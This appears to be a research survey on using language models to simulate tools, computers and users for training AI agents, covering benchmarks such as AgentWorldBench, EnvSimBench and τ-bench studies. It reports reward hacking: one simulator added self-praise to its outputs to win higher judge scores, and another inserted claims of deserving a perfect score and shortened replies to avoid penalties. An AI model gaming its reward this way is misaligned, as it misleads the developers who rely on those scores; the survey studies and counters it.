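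They tested this by training an agent purely through imitation. Each episode had five variables, A to E, linked by a new, random network of causes. An expert changed each variable in turn, observed which others changed, and then made the change that would most raise a target variable. D never influenced E in the expert's records but strongly influenced it in the tests. The agent, now making its own changes, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched simpler rules based on correlations.

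Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It first saw four worked examples in which the property that determined the reward was always one of the same two. It then had to experiment to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. When the answer was the third property, Chinchilla could find it only if the examples included explanations and reasoning. Explanations also helped when the training data didn't show which property mattered. Some agents trained on objects that stood out in colour, shape and texture all at once. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when a different object stood out in each property.

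These results assume that the training records contain experiments and that the agent can run its own when it meets a new system. The causal networks were also small and had no feedback loops. The need for live experiments matters most for simulated training. An agent can practise changing one thing at a time and checking the result in a simulator, and take that habit to a real server, but its experiments in the simulator only test how the simulator behaves.

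### What a capable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose decisions, such as forecasts, remain nearly optimal after someone interferes with the world. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. The paper proves that in almost all such problems, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of whatever determines its score. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes.

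Suppose a company starts restarting every faulty server automatically. A forecaster who knows only the old reports will still predict a 50% chance that a server recovers, while one who knows how severity affected the administrators' choices can predict 65%. A simulator's response is also a forecast, and replacing the administrators with an agent also changes how actions are chosen. To stay accurate through all such changes, a simulator would need to have learned the causal structure.

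The theorem requires robustness to every change of this local kind, in any variable, and it covers only decisions that do not alter the environment. It also does not show that text can produce such a simulator. Richens and Everitt stress that if the training data do not determine the causal structure, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do alter their environment. Their agent pursues goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in order, and on every such goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Someone who watches what it chooses when offered different goals can then estimate the probability *P* that an action leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

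√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the agent is at least 90% as good as the best agent, and a restart works 65% of the time. The estimate of that rate can be off by up to 36 percentage points when the agent handles goals of up to 5 steps, but by at most 10 when it handles goals of up to 51 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model, so skill at single tool calls is weak evidence of one.

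The proof assumes that the environment is finite, has fixed rules, is fully visible to the agent, and allows every state to be reached from every other. A booking system with hidden records and irreversible cancellations breaks the last two conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims, as its title indicates, to lift the requirement of full visibility. Within these limits, the theorem makes testing a simulator-trained agent on the real system more informative. If the agent handles many long tasks there, it must have acquired the system's probabilities from somewhere, and by the data-processing inequality, practice in simulation cannot by itself have created them. If it handles them only in simulation, the theorem shows that it has an accurate model of the simulator.

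### Predicting experiments on people

Experiments on people directly test how much present language models have learned about interventions, because the experimenter assigns the treatments at random and the results are therefore do-probabilities. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to answer as the participants would in 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, then compared its answers between conditions (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

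A correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were twice its real size, and that error could matter a good deal when an agent weighs one action against another. Published experiments can also be easier to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, but these came from well-known economics literature that a model may have read. Accuracy was lower for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

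*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) deals with both problems. Vivalt gave six models without web access the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all randomised, whose results first appeared after the models' training cutoffs, and asked for the size of each effect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect of the other papers. Its mean squared error was 39% below that of the same guess and 47% below that of always predicting no effect. Some results may still have leaked into training, though Vivalt screened for this and checked how her findings changed without the best-predicted papers.

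This is good evidence that text teaches language models something about interventions they have never seen, but weaker evidence about simulators. Vivalt asked the models for forecasts directly, and a model that can predict an effect when asked may not reproduce it when playing a participant. The models also had the researchers' plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer, so part of the accuracy may have come from the plans rather than from what the models learned in training.

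Hewitt and colleagues' method is closer to a simulated user, but simulated people can match the averages and spread of real answers and still react wrongly to the treatment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. The simulator that reproduced the server reports had the same fault. Records of real experiments can help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model's were.

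### Actions that text records poorly

People in this year's experiments probably react to a cash transfer or a reminder much as people did in the studies a model has read about. Software doesn't have to be consistent in this way. In a private booking system, the name of a field or the order of two calls may depend only on a programmer's decision, which may change in next month's version. Only documentation, logs or a real call can show what the programmer decided.

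Text also distorts how public software fails, because people tend to write about problems. Suppose administrators post about every restart that fails but only one in ten that works. If 65% of restarts work, only about 16% of the restarts in the posts will be successes, even if administrators choose at random which servers to restart. People may never post about other failures, such as a cancellation that goes through despite a timeout message, because they never find out what happened.

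Human reactions can go unrecorded too. A customer irritated by the agent's third question may close the chat and book with another airline without telling anyone. The transcript ends with the agent's question, and the lost booking appears, if anywhere, in the airline's own sales records. A survey experiment would also miss this customer's reaction, because it records only the answers of people who respond.

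## How accurately language models simulate tools and computers

The direct way to find a simulator's errors is to give it and the real system the same action and compare the responses. Researchers usually record an agent's session with a real environment, pick a turn, and give the simulator everything up to and including the agent's action at that turn. They then check the simulator's response against the recorded one. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. A wrong process number in a terminal's output does an agent no harm, but a wrong fare class in a booking record may lead it to promise a refund that the airline won't pay.

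### Grading against the real output

AgentWorldBench, the test introduced in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to compare simulated responses with real ones. The Qwen team took the test's 2,170 turns, which cover seven domains, from sessions where five strong agents worked through nine established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scores each simulated response from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (roughly, completeness without padding). The simulator's grade is the average of the five scores, rescaled so that the maximum is 100.

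The judge's instructions separate what a simulator could have worked out from what it could only guess. The contents of a file the agent has written, or the result of a calculation, must match exactly. A plausible value in the right format is enough for timestamps, process numbers and anything that was on the machine before the session began, such as the exact version of a compiler. This is fair to the simulator, but it makes the grade lenient about some of the facts that the circularity objection concerns. For example, an airline's fare records also exist before the customer writes in, so under this rule a simulated record would only have to be plausible and correctly formatted.

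Even so, the best average was 58.71 out of 100, for the larger of the Qwen team's two simulators, with GPT-5.4 just behind at 58.25. These are average grades, not percentages of correct responses. The best score was 70.10 for tool calls and 68.49 for software engineering, but only 37.82 for search. Two other judge models that the team tried gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 but ranked the simulators in nearly the same order. All three judges scored format and consistency highest and factuality lowest.

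Search is hard to simulate because a model can't deduce what is on the web today, but it can often deduce a terminal's output from things it has read. In one example in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator reasoned that a web server had never started because the program Node.js was missing. It concluded that a request to the server would return nothing, which would make the next program fail with a particular error. In another example, it correctly predicted that a file was 53 bytes by counting the characters one at a time, including the invisible line breaks.

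Simulator responses with the right format but the wrong facts can teach an agent the wrong behavior without the developer noticing. Garbage output is easier to catch because the agent fails and the developer soon finds out why. Suppose the real booking system refuses a cancellation because the passenger has flown the first leg, while the simulator returns a correctly formatted error that gives an expired credit card as the reason. The agent learns the useful skill of reading error messages and acting on them, but it also learns to ask for a new card, which won't get the ticket cancelled in the real system.

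### What ten million recordings added

The Qwen team's 10 million recorded sessions came mainly from agents carrying out automatically written tasks on the team's own virtual computers, phones and tool servers. The team added public terminal recordings and tool-call logs, and sessions from the company's ordinary model development.

Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict, token by token, the environment's side of the sessions and texts on law, medicine, industrial control and other professional subjects. It then learned from 7,094 worked examples to reason about what an action would do before writing the response. Finally, reinforcement learning on about 92,000 turns rewarded good predictions. Nine tenths of that reward came from a judge model using the same five criteria as AgentWorldBench, and the rest came from programs that checked responses against fixed rules.

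According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, this raised the smaller simulator's score (35 billion weights) from 47.73 to 56.39 and the larger one's from 54.74 to 58.71. The smaller one gained 18 points on software engineering and 11 on search, but only about 2 on web browsing. Its factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 on the five-point scale during reinforcement learning, but was still the lowest of the five dimensions at the end.

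Some of the gain may come from training on the test's own criteria. During reinforcement learning, the simulator began adding self-praise to its responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because the judge gave higher scores for it. The simulator was therefore exploiting its reward before any agent had trained on it. The team countered this with the rule-based part of the reward and a stricter judge prompt. In a separate test, programs checked whether a response obeyed instructions, reported errors where the real system would, and agreed with earlier turns. The smaller simulator rose from 48.21% to 57.28% and the larger from 60.04% to 67.12%, so much of the improvement looks real. But GPT-5.4 scored 72.93% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.72%, both without training specifically for this role. A half-point lead on the judge's scale is therefore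 weak evidence that the purpose-built simulator is more accurate.

Another of the team's experiments makes it doubtful that the improvement came from the outside information in the recordings. The team took a model of the smaller size that had not yet been trained as a simulator and applied reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone.

| Domain | Before | After training on terminal data only | Smaller simulator after full training |
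|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 65.6 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 36.7 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 64.8 |

If the columns are comparable, terminal data alone brought the model within about two points of the full simulator on software engineering and five on search. The Qwen team concludes that the training reinforced general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and terminal sessions contain almost nothing about what a search engine returns. It seems more likely that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and learned to use it when simulating an environment, for instance by answering as a machine would instead of as a helpful assistant. These explanations overlap, since the existing knowledge may well include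 general rules about the effects of actions. Under either explanation, most of what improved the search score came from pretraining, not the terminal recordings. Separate factuality scores for search would help show how much of the improvement was in content rather than presentation.

### When the simulator has all the facts

Missing facts are only one source of error. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) removed that source by giving each model the complete state of a system, a tool call and the tool's source code, so the model could work out the right answer without knowing anything else about the world. The model had to return the tool's message to the agent and a list of every change to the stored data. Its output counted as a match only if it agreed exactly with the result of running the code. The 400 samples came from 167 automatically generated systems, such as a fund manager's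 records and a phone login service.

Seven leading models of early 2026, answering without extended reasoning, predicted the data correctly in 99–100% of the 100 cases where nothing changed, but in only 10–23% of the 300 where something did. A model that always predicted "no change" would also get all 100 unchanged cases right, and would score 25% overall. The best actual overall score was 42.3%. Extended reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the cases with changes from 10% to 19% but left GPT-5.4's at about 23%.

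Accuracy fell steeply as a single call made more changes. The models were right 36–72% of the time when a call made one change, but at most 4% of the time when it made five. Some larger updates were easier because they repeated one pattern, such as a call that blocks ten consecutive days in a calendar.

Requiring an exact match is harsh here because some values are unpredictable. One call, which checked a one-time password, had to update five fields, including the current time. Qwen3.5-397B changed all five but failed because its time was 34 seconds off, a difference that would have been allowed under AgentWorldBench's rules. Liu and colleagues found unpredictable values in 28% of GPT-5.4's failures on calls with three or more changes. Counting that 28% as correct would raise its score on these calls from 19% to at most 42%, so clocks and random identifiers can't explain most of the failures.

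Liu and colleagues name three types of failure, which they call hallucination, logical inconsistency and state drift:

- **Invented state changes.** Asked to analyse one stock, Toyota, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that it had analysed two and added a full set of figures for Sony. Models also invented reasons to change nothing. When a call submitted three wildlife sightings made more than eleven days apart, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates within one minute, and three other models rejected perfectly valid latitudes.
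- **Contradictions within a response.** The paper's own example is the Sony case, though there the message and the data agree with each other. The password check gives a clearer one. Three models returned the correct success message but failed to update the field that records the verification.
- **Forgotten earlier changes.** A simulated airline might cancel a ticket on the third turn and list it as confirmed on the twelfth. EnvSimBench can't measure this, because it supplies the correct state afresh each time. Its nearest example is a task that the prompt listed as "in progress", which DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete on the grounds that it was already completed.

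An agent would not see many of these errors. On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven models returned exactly the right message in between 50% and 64% of their failures. An agent that received "ticket cancelled" from such a simulator would have no sign that the seat was still taken, and it would still receive the full reward if the reward depended only on the conversation.

An agent can discover a trick like upgrading a ticket before cancelling it only if the simulator applies its rules consistently. These models were given the rules as code and still failed to apply them in most cases with changes. Fine-tuning helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights on 6,230 examples, and it scored 45.3% overall, higher than all seven larger models, but it too scored only 2% on calls with five changes. When the code is available, a developer should run it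 instead of having a language model simulate it.

### Replaying simulated sessions in the real environment

In both of these benchmarks, every sample starts from a correct history or state, so the simulator never has to live with its own mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, let agents complete whole sessions inside a simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. Their measure is the consistency ratio:

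consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions ÷ success rate of the same agent acting in the real environment.

GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of tasks when it acted directly in WebShop, an online shop built for research. When it chose its actions in a simulated version of the shop, 16.5% of those action sequences succeeded in WebShop itself, a ratio of 0.56. A ratio of 1 would mean that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as actions chosen in WebShop.

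The simulators were small models, fine-tuned on 40,000 recorded sessions for each of three text games and 70,000 for the shop. The table gives results for one with 7 billion parameters. The table's first column of figures shows the best result from general chat models that had only three examples in their prompt, and the last column shows an average over seven agents.

| Environment | Exact match per step, best prompted model | Exact match per step, fine-tuned simulator | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned simulator |
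|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The games have a limited number of objects and fixed rules, and about 20,000 sessions were enough to learn them. The shop returns search results from a large catalogue, and accuracy there kept improving up to about 70,000 sessions. A fifth environment consisted of single calls to a wide range of software tools. The prompted models never matched the real response exactly in this environment. The fine-tuned simulator did so 49% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

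Li and colleagues raised GPT-4o's ratio for the simulated shop from 0.56 to nearly 1 by starting each session from real search results. The simulator could handle clicks and page changes well enough, but it lacked the shop's catalogue. The search results were a small amount of outside information, and they supplied the only part the simulator would otherwise have had to invent.

The ratio depends heavily on the agent. The training sessions came from GPT-4o, and a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, often took actions unlike any in them. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.70 in the science experiments and 0.16 in the shop. In a smaller trial on the science experiments, training the simulator on sessions from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. An agent at the start of reinforcement learning is also weak and tries unusual actions, so a ratio measured with a strong agent may overstate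 how accurate the simulator will be during training.

Success inside the simulator can be false as well. In the adventure games, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated session, but only 69% of its action sequences worked when replayed. In reinforcement learning, each of the others would have earned a full reward. (Replay is strict in one respect, since it fixes the actions in advance. An agent acting live could have noticed an unexpected response and changed course.)

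### How errors accumulate

If a simulator is right with probability *p* at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. A simulator with 98% accuracy per step would get 50 steps all right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To do so 90% of the time, it would need about 99.8% accuracy per step.

This calculation is a useful warning, but it can be far too pessimistic. The TextWorld simulator matched the real response exactly in 70.6% of steps, which would give ten exact matches in a row only about 3% of the time, yet its consistency ratio was 0.92. Li and colleagues note that different wordings can describe the same situation in this game, so many mismatches were harmless. An agent can also recover from some real errors, for example by repeating a search.

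The assumption that errors are independent also matters. Suppose a simulator handles nine sessions in ten perfectly but gets 20% of the steps wrong in the tenth, which involves unfamiliar software. Its average accuracy is still 98%, but because the errors are concentrated, at least 90% of sessions contain none. The agent learns well from the error-free sessions but badly from those where the simulator makes mistakes.

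In other cases the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that each error affects only one step. The simulator's responses become part of the history on which its later responses are based, so if it wrongly lists a ticket as cancelled, it may stay wrong about that ticket for the rest of the session. At 98% accuracy, a 50-step session has an average of one wrong step if errors are independent, but about 19 if the first error makes every later response wrong. Accuracy measured from correct histories does not show which of these will happen, and the simulation lemma's bound only limits the worst case.

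### Accuracy and usefulness

No fidelity score measures whether an agent trained on the simulator gets better at real tasks. The scores average over recorded actions, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the actions the simulator overrates. They also weight errors differently than training does. In the earlier cancellation example, a simulator could get both success rates wrong and still teach the agent to check first. Another simulator might get every field on the screen right except the one that determines the reward, so it could score well and still train the agent badly.

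*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that an agent trained without any extra instructions against the best-scoring simulator on AgentWorldBench fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on a benchmark of real software tools.

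## How simulated users differ from real people

Researchers can check a simulated terminal by running the same command on a real one, but this doesn't work for a simulated user because the same person might word the same complaint differently an hour later. Researchers therefore give a group of people and a group of simulators the same tasks with the same agent, then compare how the groups talk, how often the agent succeeds with each, and how they rate the agent afterwards.

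### The τ-bench customer desk

The two main comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024. An agent serves the customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and tools to look up and change records in a database. The customer has an instruction that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

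The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one correct result and its messages contain everything it was supposed to tell the customer. Otherwise it earns 0. A real program runs the shop, and a language model usually plays the customer, so a researcher can have a person play the customer instead without changing anything else.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared people with simulated users on all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 US residents, who read the instruction, played the customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much groups of people differ from one another. Then 31 language models, four of which their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people, played the same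 customers with the same agent.

Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them compare how customers talk:

- communication style, such as politeness and message length
- information pattern, meaning how much customers reveal and how early
- clarification, which includes questions, hedging and pushback
- error reaction, which includes frustration, accusations and changes of plan

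A program counts features of the customers' messages. For a feature with the value *M* among simulated customers and *H* among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7.

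The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the gap between the two rates at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is the calibration error, and the score is 100 × (1 − calibration error). The sixth score compares the simulator's survey answers with the participants' answers about the same conversations.

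The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. Some simulators came fairly close to people on information pattern, where the best scored 88.9 and people scored 97.9. The gap was wider on communication style, where the best simulator scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

### An easier customer

In one of the retail tasks, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The participant gave further details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

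The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". They attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer all their information at the start, cooperate when the agent makes a mistake, and rarely get annoyed.

That is plausible, but the study didn't vary these habits one at a time. Part of the gap of up to 14 points may instead come from participants playing their roles imperfectly, since they were acting out somebody else's wishes. If a participant forgot the condition about the keyboard, the final state of the database would be wrong and the reward would be 0, even if the agent had done exactly as asked. Real customers make mistakes too, but they usually know what they want.

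Simulated users can also make an agent perform worse than it does with real people. This happened with all four of the models fine-tuned to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the models' trouble following a complicated instruction, since the models didn't behave more realistically by the other measures.

A simulator can be unrealistic even if agents succeed about as often with it as with real people. As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as when one group of people was compared with the others. But its overall index was only 60.3, because it talked so differently from people. A developer who only wants to estimate how often an agent will succeed might accept such a simulator, but it would be a worse choice for teaching an agent how to deal with a terse or confused customer.

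### Kind ratings and a strict reward

Simulated customers also tend to rate the agent too generously. The survey asked whether the agent felt human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's answers about the same conversations were on average 1.11 steps more positive than the participants' answers, which is more than half of the scale. On a five-point question about using the agent again, its answers were 0.83 steps more positive.

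GPT-5.1 was a little stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive. They analysed only GPT-5.1 closely, but report that the other models generally showed similar patterns.

τ-bench's own reward avoids a model's kindness by checking the database, but it agrees poorly with what people thought of the service. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned the full reward. On a scale where 0 means no association between the reward and their verdict and 1 means a perfect one, the result was 0.168. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance hardly differed between rewarded and unrewarded conversations.

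The database check can be right even when a customer disagrees with it, because the customer can't see the database. If an airline's agent refunds a partly flown ticket against the policy, for example, the customer leaves happy but the agent deserves its reward of 0. Later audits of τ-bench did find that some of its rewards are faulty. The agent also usually earned a 1 for correctly refusing a request that the policy ruled out, so a granted request and a refused one can receive the same reward. The reward measures whether the agent left the records as it should have, so an agent trained on it alone gets no signal about whether the customer found the conversation exhausting.

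### A second study, with a different pattern of errors

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With GPT-4o or Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer, the success rate was in between. A developer who switched to a newer simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

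Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of the retail tasks and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50.0% with simulated customers. On tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. They conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues found mostly overestimates.

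Much of this disagreement comes from how each study defined difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%). The average success rate with simulated customers therefore had to be 50%. On the 0% tasks, the success rate with real people could not be lower than with simulated customers.

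Chance biases the results in the same direction. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time with a simulated customer, it will still fail all five runs about one time in three. The task will then count as one the agent never completes with simulated customers, though a few more runs would have raised its success rate. Zhou and colleagues instead defined a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all their simulators, so unlucky runs with one simulator could not decide the label alone. With GPT-4o as the customer, the calibration error was 9.6 points in their study and 15.1 points in Seshadri and colleagues', although the agents and tasks also differed.

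The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to attribute to chance in how the tasks were selected. The agent averaged 67.8% on all retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so chance should, if anything, have made tasks at the 60% level look slightly too hard. Yet the agent did much worse on them when people played the customer. This finding rests on only three tasks, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result. Both studies found that the agent did worse overall with American participants than with a typical simulator.

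Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to see who had caused the failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. The human customers misread things, left out parts of a request or were unclear. A developer who studied only simulated failures would mostly find mistakes in how the agent carried out a request, and would rarely see it fail to work out what the customer wanted.

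### Whom the simulators match worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English in the United States. The simulated customers, which had no assigned background, represented the Black speakers less accurately than the White speakers.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
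| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It reached 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that age group included only 22 speakers of the vernacular. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

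The calibration errors for single groups are uncertain, because about 40 people with four tasks each provide only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few, chance alone produces an error of several points. India's tie with the worst-matched Americans could easily change if the study were repeated. The gap between the two American groups is more reliable because it appeared in all three age bands.

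The cause is unclear. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length, with similar rates of questions and polite expressions. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of the vernacular, compared with 25.2% of conversations with the other group. Since the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study can't show whether the dialect itself was the problem.

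Both studies concern customer service in English. Zhou and colleagues warn that coding, research and clinical conversations each need their own comparison with people. For medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomized study. Trials of this kind can provide human results for checking simulated patients.

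### Why a helpful model makes a poor customer

A chat model first learns from text in which plenty of people ramble, complain and give up. Its developers then train it to be a helpful assistant. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) largely blame this second stage for pulling models towards one agreeable way of talking. An assistant is supposed to give complete information, stay polite and try another way when something fails, whereas a person with a broken air purifier often leaves out details, gets rude and gives up.

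Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are two of the weakest simulators on τ-bench by the behavioural measures. They scored 45.3 and 44.9 on error reaction, while people scored 93.5. Newer models don't necessarily simulate customers better. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overall index of 74.7, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7.

Helpfulness training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are assistants too, and both scored about 88 on error reaction. The training also helps in some ways, because a simulated customer has to follow its instructions as well as sound like a customer, and a model trained only to continue text is bad at following instructions. On the 23 tests in *ODYSSIM* of how well a model simulates people, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 48.3 after assistant training, while the base version averaged 26.9.

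### Asking the model to be more human

Changing the prompt is the easiest fix to try, but it can make simulated users less realistic in some ways. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The share of messages containing a long dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

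Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results. When they told the simulator to use polite expressions sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased it by 8.6. Without human results to compare, a developer wouldn't know whether a prompt had made the simulator more or less like real users.

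### Training on records of people

Fine-tuning adds outside information from records of what people really said. *ODYSSIM* uses 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chat logs, forum discussions and psychology experiments. It then trains the resulting model, OSim-8B, on the 23 tests through reinforcement learning and imitation of the best results. OSim-8B's training data contained no customer-service conversations with tools, but it scored 93.2 for error reaction on τ-bench, close to the score for people.

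OSim-8B's score is impressive for a small model, but it measures less than its name suggests. A program searches the customer's messages for words of frustration, accusation or a change of plan, without checking whether the agent has just made an error. OSim-8B uses such words about as often as people do, but it may still express annoyance at the wrong moments. Its overall index was also slightly below that of DeepSeek-V3.1, which matched people's ratings and success rates better.

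When trained with reinforcement learning, the simulator also learned to exploit its rewards. In social role-plays scored by a judge model, it inserted remarks claiming that the relationship deserved a perfect score, much as the Qwen team's tool simulator had learned to praise its own output. Under another reward, which subtracted points for each mistake, it shortened its replies to phrases such as "I'm fine", which contained little to penalize. Penalizing remarks flagged by a detector fixed the first problem, and a different scoring method with a length check fixed the second.

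### Rewards for passing as human

If the goal is to sound like a person, the reward can test for that. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, base theirs on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. A judge model reads a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real one seems more likely to be genuine, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

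(min{*s*, 5} − 1)/6.

A score of 4 means the judge has no preference. Because the cap is 5, the simulator gains a little by seeming slightly more human than the human, but nothing by scoring higher. In early experiments, scores above 5 were a sign that the simulator was exploiting the judge.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real message. A perfect imitation would have fooled them half the time. On Reddit discussions, the new reward raised the share of simulated messages they picked from 41% to 50%. On chat conversations, the share was already 49% after simple fine-tuning, and the reward raised it to 57%. This is above half, which means people found the simulated messages somewhat more convincing than the real ones. The simulator had probably learned what people expect a human to write.

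The test also covers only one message at a time, so a simulator could pass it at every turn and still never ask for the thermostat. Wang and colleagues tried their chat simulator on conversations with a practical task, but they measured how human it sounded and how closely it matched the real replies, not whether it pursued the user's goal.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, reward both. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts as a model with 8 billion weights that they fine-tuned on the human side of conversations with chatbots. It then learns by reinforcement from the reward

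quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

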